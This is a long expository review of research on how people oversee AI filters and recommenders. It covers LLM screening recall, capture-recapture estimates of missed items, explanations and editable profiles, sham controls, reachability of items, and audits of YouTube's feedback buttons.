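Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study on a question, which can mean reading thousands of titles and abstracts. Many now use a language model as a filter, giving it criteria in plain language and letting it decide which papers to read in full. The researchers often have human decisions to compare with the model's, so they can measure its recall.

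Recall varies widely. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three models had a recall of between 77% and 100% across five reviews. Some of these reviews were small, and finding all 20 eligible studies in a review shows with 95% confidence only that recall is above 86%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports 67.5% and 80% for two versions of Meta's Llama model, too low to let either exclude papers by itself. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes a model trained for one review that would have missed 8.8% of the studies that belonged in it. People don't necessarily have higher recall. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports 86.6% for both humans and models, though humans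 let through fewer irrelevant papers.

A common safeguard is to have people settle disagreements between models. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model to judge the abstracts independently, and a human decided the cases where they differed. The emergency department team also had humans check cases where the models had low confidence. For *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a model sorted abstracts into five levels of relevance, and a person checked the titles or abstracts of everything above the lowest level. This procedure missed nothing in a validation test.

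Checking disagreements between two models cannot reveal a paper that both wrongly exclude, and such papers may be common. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on 1,131 papers about the social meaning of gaze. A lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82–83% of the 316 eligible papers. The researchers never assessed the full text of 272 papers, 63 of them because they couldn't obtain it, so the true percentages may be lower.

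The two GPT-5.4 runs had the same instructions but reached different decisions on 94 papers, 29 of them eligible. Keeping every paper that either run selected would have raised recall to about 87%, but about 40 eligible papers would still have been missing. If the runs had made their errors independently, both would have missed only about 10.

### Estimating misses from overlaps

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals several times and counting how many they catch more than once. Bron and colleagues applied the same idea to document review, using five different selection methods in place of repeated catches. Let *f*₁ be the number of relevant documents that exactly one method has found, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two have found. Chao's estimator puts the number that none of them has found at

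*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

There are probably many more documents to find if most have turned up only once, but few if most have turned up twice.

In one example, a collection of 2,481 documents contained 120 relevant ones. After a simulated reviewer had read 500 documents, the five methods had together found 92 of the relevant ones. Of these, 40 had each been found by only one method and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives 40²/(2 × 33), or about 24 missing documents, for an estimated total of 116. The 95% confidence interval for the total was 103 to 145.

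The estimate depends on the methods searching independently. The two GPT-5.4 runs didn't, and their estimate was far too low. Of the eligible papers, 29 turned up in only one run and about 246 in both, so the formula gives 29²/492, or about 2 missing papers, when about 40 were actually missing. Bron and colleagues used four different learning algorithms and a random sampler, which should make shared errors less common. They still describe the estimate as a lower bound, because some documents are harder to find than others.

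They tested the estimator in 2,820 simulated reviews with a target of 95% recall. Reviews that relied on the estimate alone to decide when to stop reached the target only 10% of the time. Reviews that stopped only once the upper end of the confidence interval indicated that they had reached the target did so 70% of the time, but the reviewer had to read 40% of the documents on average. Reading that much may be acceptable for a team that already plans to read a large part of a collection, but few people would read 40% of their unfiltered mail to check a filter.

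### How reliably people notice rare items

All these calculations assume that users recognise a miss when they see one. Experiments on visual search suggest that they often won't. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people overlooked 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of cancer in medical images. In the example, only 0.53% of hidden items are misses, so they are even rarer than the targets in Wolfe's 1% condition.

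Reading an email subject line is different from searching a picture, so the same error rate may not apply. But if the user overlooked 30% of the misses in a sample, they would need to read about 800 hidden items instead of 560 to have a 95% chance of noticing one. Finding none in a sample of 300 would then guarantee a recall of only 77% instead of 83%.

Lapses of attention seem to explain much of why people miss rare items. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing the rare ones. Telling people to try harder or slow down may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing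 people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

Inserting known targets can also help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when some trials contained a known target and gave feedback afterwards. An email program could do this by mixing messages the user has already marked as relevant into a sample of hidden ones. It could also count how many of these the user overlooked and adjust the estimate of elusion accordingly. However, the benefit was largely limited to the kinds of target inserted. Adding known invoices might help a user spot other invoices but not an unexpected job offer.

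### How often people look

Many people say that they check their spam folders. In a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to Virus Bulletin's website, *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) found that 52% did so regularly and 12% never did. Readers of a computer security site are probably more careful than most. The DMA, a marketing trade body, reports that 48% of consumers check at least daily, another 29% weekly and 5% never. ZeroBounce's *Into The Inbox* found less frequent checking in a survey of 1,091 people, with 25% looking only a few times a year and 14% never.

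These surveys are self-reported and don't measure how much of the folder people read. In the example, someone who read 20 random hidden items every day would find a miss about every nine days, or about every 13 days if they overlooked 30% of the misses. People may look even less often in places they don't think of as filters. A quarter of ZeroBounce's respondents said they never opened their Promotions tab, one of the tabs Google's AI Inbox also ignores.

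## Showing users what the filter believes about them

A user who finds a wrongly hidden item can restore it, but to prevent the next mistake they need to know why the filter hid it. A developer can help by attaching a reason to each item, listing the interests the filter has inferred, or showing the user profile as sentences the user can edit. Some systems rank items using the same information they display. Others rank items some other way and generate the displayed description afterwards, so the description can be wrong and editing it may have no effect.

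### What people know without these displays

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each one to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it definitely would and did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

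Long experience of the feed didn't seem to help people notice the filter. Those who knew about it had not been members for noticeably longer than those who didn't, and Facebook did not hide a noticeably larger share of their friends' posts. But they used the site more actively, visiting about 27 times a day on average compared with 7. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post had reached. People learned less about the filter from using the feed's settings, which 19 of the 25 unaware participants had done.

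The researchers then showed participants all their friends' recent posts next to the ones that had appeared in the feed. Seven people had assumed that certain friends never posted, when Facebook had hidden their posts. Others had concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them. Participants were fairly content with the filter's choice of posts but much less so with its choice of people. When they sorted ten shown and ten hidden posts themselves, they moved only 17% to the other category. When they sorted their friends into "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, they moved 43% to a different category.

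More people probably know about feed algorithms now than in 2015, but people can know that a filter exists without knowing what it has inferred about them. They fill the gap with informal explanations, which researchers call folk theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, also based on interviews with 40 Facebook users, identified ten of them. Some participants deliberately ignored certain friends to make their posts disappear, and some commented on their own posts to spread them further. In earlier research that the paper cites, teenagers added product names to their posts because they believed the algorithm favoured commercial keywords. Other people blocked new mothers for posting too many baby photos, although the photos appeared so often because other users liked them.

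Folk theories can be right, but users have few ways to test them. Two to six months after the interviews, 21 of the 30 participants who replied to a follow-up said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. They also felt more in control. The study did not measure whether their efforts changed their feeds.

### A reason attached to each item

Facebook and TikTok attach "why you see this" explanations to some items. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels give only broad categories and don't indicate how much each signal contributed. Users also usually can't correct the reason a label gives. And because a label is attached to an item on the screen, it can't explain why something else is missing.

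*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) calls an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it includes everything the model uses. Describing a neural network as a simple decision tree is unsound. Listing only the ten most influential of a model's 10,000 features is incomplete, and a user who corrects one of the ten may find that the unlisted features outweigh the correction.

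Wu and colleagues designed more detailed labels for a mock-up of TikTok. Users could move sliders to set the influence of five kinds of data, such as searches, stated interests and friends' activity. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most, so someone who turned up "interaction patterns" should see more green icons. This would give users a quick way to check that the sliders worked, but only if the icons were accurate, since software could recolour them without changing the videos. The 19 people who tried the mock-up responded well to the idea. Because the mock-up had no working recommender, the study is evidence about what people want but didn't test whether they could control a feed this way.

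### Correcting the reasons

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a program that users could correct through the explanations it showed them, an approach they call explanatory debugging. It looked like an email application and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each message, it displayed the words that had influenced the decision, with the more influential words in larger type. A separate chart listed every word the classifier used, with a bar for each folder. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down.

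The classifier treated each word as a separate piece of evidence. It estimated how likely a word was to appear in a folder as

(*p* + *F*) / (the total of *p* + *F* for all the words it used),

where *F* is how often the word appears in the labelled messages for that folder and *p* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1. Dragging a bar changed *p*.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together appear 40 times in each folder's labelled messages. "Goalie" appears once in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. Its estimated likelihood is 2/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message doubles the odds that the message is about hockey. If the user raises *p* for hockey from 1 to 9, the likelihood for hockey becomes 10/58, and each "goalie" multiplies the odds by 8.6. As the user labels more messages and *F* grows, the program increases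 *p* in proportion, so the correction keeps its effect.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones per folder. One group could see the explanations and edit the words, while the other could only label messages. Each classifier's score was its F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

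| | Labels only (37 people) | Explanations and editable words (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier they used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when retrained on every word in their labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier worked (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who saw the explanations built a better classifier than people who didn't, using about a quarter as many labels. But EluciDebug started with only ten words and allowed no more than 50, so that people could read the whole list. When the researchers removed this limit, the group without explanations, which had labelled more messages, did better. A model small enough to explain completely may therefore be less accurate than a larger one, at least when the user labels as many as 182 messages.

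Few people will do that for a personal filter, and one-sided feedback means they can't label messages they don't see. Editing words avoids this problem because it requires no examples. Someone looking for a flat could tell the filter to favour "tenancy" before it had shown them any message containing the word.

In some ways, the participants' task was easier than overseeing a real filter. Each message had a correct folder and participants could open any message, whereas a real user may have only a vague idea of what is relevant and may be unable to see most of the evidence. Even with these advantages, participants who were given explanations understood only part of how the classifier worked. They understood the role of individual words well, but scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about its other source of evidence, the relative size of the two folders, although EluciDebug showed this in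 a bar chart under the words.

### Lists of inferred interests

Many recommenders store a user profile as an embedding, a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, observe that profiles based on ratings are also hard to change, because users whose interests change usually have to revise many old ratings. They built a film recommender that stored preferences as tags and pairs of tags instead. A template turned these into statements such as "You don't like [one tag] unless [another tag]", followed by an example.

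Participants read the statements about themselves and chose the versions that described their tastes most accurately. The researchers then compared the recommendations from the corrected profile with those from the original. This is a stronger test than a satisfaction survey because it measures how the corrections changed the recommendations.

The tags did drive the ranking, but Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that the statements left out the weight the recommender gave each tag. A user could learn that the system had recorded an interest in prison films, but not how much it counted. Users could also remove parts of statements but not write their own.

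Longer lists of inferred interests are more complete but take longer to check. One compromise is to let users choose how much they see. For example, *Open, Scrutable and Explainable Interest Models for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021) describes an application that explains the interests it infers at several levels of detail.

If a platform keeps its profile secret, separate software can try to reconstruct one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, built such a tool for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Whenever the user clicks a post, the tool pairs it with one they ignored at the same moment. A language model suggests why the user preferred the first, and the tool combines these reasons into a ranked list of interests. A chatbot then discusses the list with the user and turns their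 objections into plain-language filtering rules, which the user can edit before approving.

Showing users a list of what the filter believes about them can expose mistakes that would otherwise be hard to trace. One person Liu and colleagues interviewed had searched for adult products once, out of curiosity, and kept getting recommendations for them. But the list is the tool's own estimate, and Zhihu's profile of the user stays hidden. Correcting the list doesn't directly change how Zhihu ranks posts. The tool's rules only remove posts Zhihu has already selected, so the tool can't recover anything Zhihu left out.

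The tool logs every post it removes and the reason. Users can check this log for mistakes and, unlike in an ordinary spam folder, see which rule to change. In a one-week trial with 24 people, Liu and colleagues found that the tool helped participants express what they wanted to avoid and filter it out.

### Profiles written in sentences

Radlinski and colleagues propose making a short written profile the only information a recommender has about a person's tastes. A language model would summarise the user's past behaviour in a few sentences, and the recommender would rank items using only those sentences. Users who read the profile would therefore see exactly what information about them the recommender uses.

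In one invented example, a user has rated nine films and given *The Hangover* a low rating. The filter's summary of the user's tastes includes "I don't like romantic comedies". The user corrects it to say that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies. This correction conveys the distinction more directly than any number of clicks on a "not interested" button would.

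Radlinski and colleagues tried the ranking step with LaMDA, a Google language model, using one-line requests instead of full profiles. The model suggested suitable films, but some of its reasons were false. It recommended *Se7en* to someone who wanted the murderer involved from the beginning, and its explanation was that the film reveals the killer at the start, when it does so much later. A recommender can thus work from an accurate profile and still give an invented reason for a choice.

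A written profile can also mislead by omission. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a system that wrote profiles from people's reviews. Because the average rating was 4 out of 5, the vast majority of profiles contained only things the person liked. A user who checked such a profile for errors might agree with every sentence and still not know what the system was ranking low. To find out why the system had missed something they wanted, they would have to notice which of their interests the profile left out.

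Even when the ranking depends on the profile, an edit may not have the intended effect. Radlinski and colleagues note that people who could edit their profiles in early filtering systems failed to improve the results, though those profiles consisted of keywords. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested edits to profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings. They added a sentence such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies", then ranked 100 films, 50 of which had the feature named in the sentence. The features were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies.

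They compared two ranking methods. In one, a language model read the profile and scored each film. The other used embeddings to measure how similar the profile was to each film's description. Converted into places on the list of 100, the average film with the feature moved as follows:

| Ranking method | After a request for more | After a request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | Up 2.4 places | Down 1.3 places |
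| Similarity of profile and description | Up 3.2 places | Up 2.4 places |

With the similarity method, asking not to see something moved it up the list, probably because a profile containing the words "mystery movies" resembles the description of a mystery film even when the word "not" precedes them. The language model moved films in the right direction, but not far. If the films began in random order, moving all the unwanted ones to the bottom would lower them by an average of 25 places.

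Zhou and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and larger ones may follow such edits better. But they had already excluded content warnings that language models often rejected or misinterpreted, so the test left out some of the hardest cases. A user in this experiment would have seen an accurate sentence in a profile that did control the ranking, and would have had no reason to suspect that the sentence was having the opposite effect.

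### Feeling in control without having it

If people can't tell what an edit did, a display could make them feel in control when they aren't. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested this with a slider that was supposed to adjust a Twitter feed by popularity. For some participants, it shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often took responsibility, even when the slider was random. This is worse for oversight than a control people know is broken, because people who think the control works have no reason to report it or look for another.

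*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), which Vaccaro co-authored, found a much smaller effect. In its main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The largest difference between any two conditions was about 0.13 points, whereas the sham slider in 2018 had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

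The original slider may not have been a true placebo. Participants in 2018 saw ten posts at a time and had to move the slider to see others, so even the random version was useful to them. Participants in 2025 could see more by scrolling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, also suggests that such illusions are uncommon. It found that having a choice between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to get a result they preferred.

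However, Hsu and colleagues' results don't show that users can recognise a working control. Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Using the slider multiplied the estimated odds of feeling in control by 1.3 if it worked and by 1.5 if it was a sham. The plausible ranges for these figures overlap almost completely, so people's sense of control gave little indication of whether their slider worked.

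Users can also make the opposite mistake and think that a working control does nothing. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between feeling in control and having control, and notes that users may fail to notice even large effects of a control that works. A developer who relied on user satisfaction could therefore keep a useless control or remove a good one.

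### Studies that can tell the difference

An experiment can measure the feeling separately by giving some people a sham control. Hsu and colleagues used five conditions, which also let them test other reasons why a slider might please people:

| Condition | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| No control, newest posts first | The baseline |
| No control, random order | Whether people simply enjoy a shuffled feed |
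| Working slider | The combined effect of having control and feeling in control |
| Sham slider | The effect of believing in the control |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | Whether clicking is satisfying in itself |

The researchers could also compare people who had a slider but didn't use it with people who had none. This tests whether simply having a control reassures people, although those who ignore a slider may differ from those who try it.

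Measuring the effect on the filter requires data about the items. Kulesza and colleagues could score each classifier against the correct folders, and Zhou and colleagues could measure how far films moved. Neither method is enough for a personal filter, because only the user can decide which items are relevant, and a user who has just edited a profile may be inclined to think the results have improved.

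A blind comparison would deal with both problems. After an edit, the software could run the old and new versions of the filter on the same 1,000 items and find those that only one version would show. The user could then judge just those items, without knowing which version would show each one. On each item, one version must be right and the other wrong. If there were 20 such items and the edit had no tendency to help or harm, the new version would be right on 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time.

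The 20 items would include any the edit had newly hidden, so the user would also see misses the edit had caused. A control that did nothing would produce no disagreements. One that shuffled items at random would produce many, but the new version would not tend to be right more often than chance.

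## How far a user's actions can change what is shown

A user can learn from a blind comparison whether a particular edit improved their filter, but not whether any edit would have brought a missing item into view. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) proposed a measure of this called reachability. An item is reachable if some permitted change to a user's ratings would cause the recommender to show it. If no such change exists, the user can't get the recommender to show the item, so reachability is an upper limit on their influence.

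The system's design determines which changes a user can make. Dean and colleagues consider two kinds. History edits change ratings the user has already given, such as an old five-star rating for a film they no longer like. With reactions, the user rates newly recommended items and the old ratings stay fixed. A platform that doesn't let people revise past ratings allows only reactions. A "rating" can also be an implicit signal.

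### An item that nobody can reach

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers. To score an item for a user, the software multiplies the matching numbers in their two vectors and adds the results. For a user at (2, 1), an item at (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The software learns the item vectors from everyone's ratings, then fits each user's vector to that user's own ratings. In this analysis, changing a rating moves the user's own vector but not the item vectors.

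Suppose a recommender shows only the highest-scoring of four items: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.2, 0.2) and D = (−1, −1).

| User vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | 2 |

C never comes first, even for the user whose vector is identical to C's. The reason is that C equals 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D, so for every user

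score of C = 0.4 × score of A + 0.4 × score of B + 0.2 × score of D.

The three weights add up to 1, so C's score is an average of the other three. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so no set of ratings can put C on top.

On a graph, A, B and D are the corners of a triangle and C is inside it. Dean and colleagues proved that, in general, when a recommender of this type shows one item, the items that some user could reach are those at the corners of the convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the items.

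The rule applies to a fixed set of candidates competing for one place. If the recommender showed two items, the user at (1, 0) would get A and then C. If it dropped items the user had already seen, as film recommenders often do, the same user would get C first after seeing A. Many recommenders also add a bonus for items that people generally rate highly, and a bonus of 0.5 for C would put it first for the user at (0.2, 0.2). In a mail filter with a fixed threshold, items don't compete for places. With a threshold of 1, a user at (3, 3) would receive C, which scores 1.2, as well as A and B, which each score 3.

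### An item that one user can't reach

Some items are reachable for one user but not for another. Suppose a new user has rated only A, and the recommender measures ratings relative to the average and drops items the user has seen. The rating can move the user's vector only to points of the form (*x*, 0), so B always scores 0. If the user rated A above average, *x* is positive and C comes first; if below, *x* is negative and D comes first. B is out of reach for this user, although it is at a corner of the triangle.

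Rating C as well would let the user move in any direction and so reach B. Dean and colleagues proved that users can reach every available item if they control at least as many ratings as there are numbers in a vector. The proof assumes that the rated items differ enough from one another and that ratings can take any value, which star ratings can't.

The example also shows that a user may have to give a false rating to reach an item. A user who enjoyed A but now wants D has to say they disliked A, and this rating would also affect all their later recommendations.

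### How many films are out of reach

Dean and colleagues tested recommenders they had trained on MovieLens 10M, a public dataset of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. For each film, they checked whether it would appear on the list of an imagined user with the same vector. A film that passes this test is available, but one that fails may be available too. In the example, C fails even after A has gone, although the user at (1, 0) could reach it.

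With 16 numbers in each vector, only about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings, a pattern that one-sided feedback could perpetuate.

Longer vectors make more films reachable in principle, but users need more ratings to benefit. In a second test, with 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, people with long rating histories could reach more films with long vectors, while short vectors were better for people with short histories and for those who could react to only five new films. These results are optimistic because the test included only popular films and allowed fractional ratings.

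Users could reach slightly more films by reacting to five random films than by reacting to the five with the highest predicted ratings. Exploration therefore also gives users more varied items to react to when they want to change what they are shown.

Software that searches documents by comparing vectors has similar limits. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that a significant proportion of a collection may lie inside the convex hull of the document vectors, so that no query can make those documents the top match. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that the number of dimensions in the vectors also restricts which sets of documents a query can return. A personal filter that compares a written profile with incoming text in this way could have the same limits, and rewording the profile wouldn't remove them.

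### Reachability as a probability

Recommenders often add some randomness, so an item can appear even if it doesn't have the highest score. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore measure the highest probability of seeing an item that a user could achieve through any permitted action. In their model, the probability of showing item *i* is

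e^(*βsᵢ*) / (the total of e^(*βs*) for all candidate items),

where *s* is an item's score and a higher *β* makes the choice less random. Among the four items above, a purely random choice would show C 25% of the time. No user vector can raise this above about 25.8%, whereas the right vector can bring the probability of A as close to 100% as the user likes.

Curmei and colleagues applied the measure to film ratings (MovieLens 1M), records of the artists people listened to (LastFM) and news clicks (MIND). To see whether users could overcome a bias towards highly rated films, they used the film data to compare a vector-based recommender with a neighbourhood method, which scores an item using the user's ratings of similar items.

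When users took no strategic action, the rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of appearing was 0.87 for the vector method and 0.95 for the neighbourhood method, where 1 is a perfect match. When each user took the best possible action for each film, the correlation fell to 0.57 for the vector method but only to 0.94 for the neighbourhood method, whose users could do almost nothing about the bias towards highly rated films.

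Users' influence also depended on what they did. With the neighbourhood method, editing past ratings gave them the most influence, while rating the next films on the list gave them little because those films were similar to one another. A platform that uses such a method but lets users react only to its latest recommendations would therefore deny them the more effective way to change what they see.

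Curmei and colleagues showed that a developer can make items reachable without reducing accuracy. The developer adds one number to each item's vector so that all the vectors have the same length, which puts every item at a corner. In the example, the items become A = (1, 0, 1), B = (0, 1, 1), C = (0.2, 0.2, 1.39) and D = (−1, −1, 0). Existing users get a 0 as their third number, so every predicted score stays the same. But if new ratings moved a user to (0, 0, 1), C would have a predicted score of 1.39, ahead of A and B at 1. The method requires users to control at least one more rating than before.

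### Several rounds of feedback

Both of these studies consider a single round of ratings and recommendations. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to several rounds in two ways. Past-*k* reachability is the highest probability of seeing an item now that a user could have achieved by rating their last *k* items differently. Future-*k* reachability is the highest probability they could achieve over the next *k* rounds, when each rating also affects which item they rate next.

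The two versions help to answer different complaints. If someone's feed contains only cat videos, the past version tests whether the feed would have been more varied if they had responded differently. If so, their own choices are part of the explanation. The future version tests whether they could now steer the feed towards dog videos.

On MovieLens 1M, users could influence their recommendations more over five rounds than over one. Sharma and colleagues measure this influence as lift, the probability that an item is recommended after the user's best action divided by the probability before it. When the recommender was nearly deterministic (*β* = 5), editing the last five ratings produced some lifts of around 1,000. When it was more random (*β* = 0.8), most lifts were only slightly above 1. Randomness gives more items some chance of appearing but reduces the user's influence over which ones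 do.

Large lifts can be misleading, because a thousandfold increase from one in a million is only one in a thousand. Average lifts were much smaller. In a separate comparison of future reachability, the mean was 1.37 for the 30 most popular films and 1.18 for 30 films of middling popularity, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

Users had less influence over a recurrent neural network, which reads a person's ratings in order, than over the vector-based recommender. But other people could also influence the vector-based recommender more easily. For most pairs of users in it, one person's ratings either barely affected the other's recommendations or changed them almost completely.

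### The effort of reaching an item

Some philosophers hold that oversight requires causal power, which a user lacks over an item they can't reach. Even when the user can reach the item, they may find that power hard to use. Curmei and colleagues call reachability "necessary but not sufficient", because choosing the best action may require full knowledge of how the model works. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) similarly distinguishes the best recall that the document vectors allow in document search from the recall that trained software achieves.

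Dean and colleagues estimate effort by how far a user's ratings would have to differ from those the recommender predicts. If it predicts ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for three films, and the user has to give them 1, 5 and 3 to be shown a fourth, the effort is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. This assumes that the predictions are close to the user's honest opinions. It also omits the work of finding out which ratings to give, which may be the larger part. They warn that if the estimate doesn't match how people behave, the analysis could give "an appearance of fairness without substance".

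Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested how well AI agents could influence what a recommender showed them without seeing its inner workings. The agents clicked on items in simulated film and shopping services to bring up as many items as possible from a target category. On the film data, 26 trained agents together found between 4% and 27% of the target items in 20 rounds, depending on the recommender. This was only 1.2 to 1.7 times what 26 agents found by clicking at random.

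Rare items were especially hard to find. The agents found 6.8% of film noir titles, a category of 44 films, compared with 19.6% of war films. But they found only 6.4% of the 471 romances, possibly because romances are so varied that no single pattern of clicks leads to them. Even after 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the targets. This result shows only what these agents found, and other actions might have reached more, although the paper treats it as a strict upper limit.

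Real recommenders are even harder to work out, because several components may propose items before anything ranks them. *FunnelAudit* (2026) investigates why one such system left *Mary Poppins* out of a top ten. Switching off one component didn't bring the film back, but combining that with another change did. An auditor with access to the system can try such combinations, but an ordinary user can't.

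### Steering a live TikTok feed

In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed software to learn by trial and error which actions bring a chosen topic or mood into a TikTok feed. The software would receive a higher reward the closer the next video was to the target, and would gradually favour the actions that earned the most. But learning this way would have required thousands of videos per topic, with each thousand taking at least about eight hours, and TikTok sometimes blocked further viewing.

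For the actual tests, Le and colleagues therefore replaced the learning with a fixed rule. The software liked a video if a classifier rated it a match for the target with more than 50% confidence, and otherwise skipped it. This phase ended once the software had gone through at least 100 videos and had liked four of the last ten. The software then scrolled through 50 more without liking any, to test whether the effect lasted. In a control run, it only scrolled.

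After about 100 videos, the feed had shown three times as many pet videos as the control run and, in a separate test, twice as many sports videos. These rates held for the next 50 videos. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no noticeable difference, but liking sad videos about mental health doubled their number, which reached three times that of the control by the end of the run. Likes could therefore steer the feed by topic but apparently not by mood alone.

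This is evidence that a simple, consistent habit can change a real feed without any knowledge of the model. But there was only one run for each target, so chance may explain some of the differences. Fifty videos is also a short test of whether a change lasts. The software started each run with a fresh feed, while most people who want to correct a filter already have a long history with it. In the simulations by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, agents took about nine rounds to reverse an established interest. Reachability also concerns particular items, and a feed with more pet videos may still leave out the one a user wants.

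### Giving users more ways to reach items

A user can sometimes get past the limits of a feed by using other parts of the same platform. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes an AI agent that opens the pages of promising items, collects the related items listed there and picks new recommendations according to the user's written request. In the four-item example, C can never come first in the main recommendations, but it would be the first related item on A's page, because it is closer to A than B or D is.

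Sato tested the agent on simulated services built from public data. In one test, the target was a list of ten films, five from before 1990 and five from 1990 or later. The service's own recommendations met this target for none of 100 users, while the agent met it for 68%, opening eight pages each time. On a shopping dataset, the agent produced an even mix of cheap and expensive products 64% of the time, compared with 16% for the service. An AI tool that only reordered the service's recommendations did no better than the service, because it couldn't add new items.

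The agent still can't find an item unless a chain of related pages leads to it. It works around the service's ranking without correcting it, so the benefit lasts only while the user keeps running the agent. The service may also count the agent's page visits as signs of the user's interest.

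## Do the "not interested" buttons work?

People who want to correct a feed often want less of something, and most platforms have buttons for this. On YouTube, users can press "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Dislike", or remove a video from their watch history. TikTok also has a "Not interested" button. Audits show that these buttons reduce unwanted recommendations, but estimates of how much vary widely. Two audits of YouTube's "Not interested" button, both with data from 2022, found reductions of 11% and 88%.

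### A randomised trial with volunteers

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons on people who were using the site as usual. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no extra button.

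The dummy button let Mozilla separate the effect of the signals from changes that would have happened anyway. Someone who rejects a video about an election the day before the vote will probably see fewer such videos a month later, whatever the button does. Mozilla found that similar recommendations became rarer over the weeks, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the buttons' effect.

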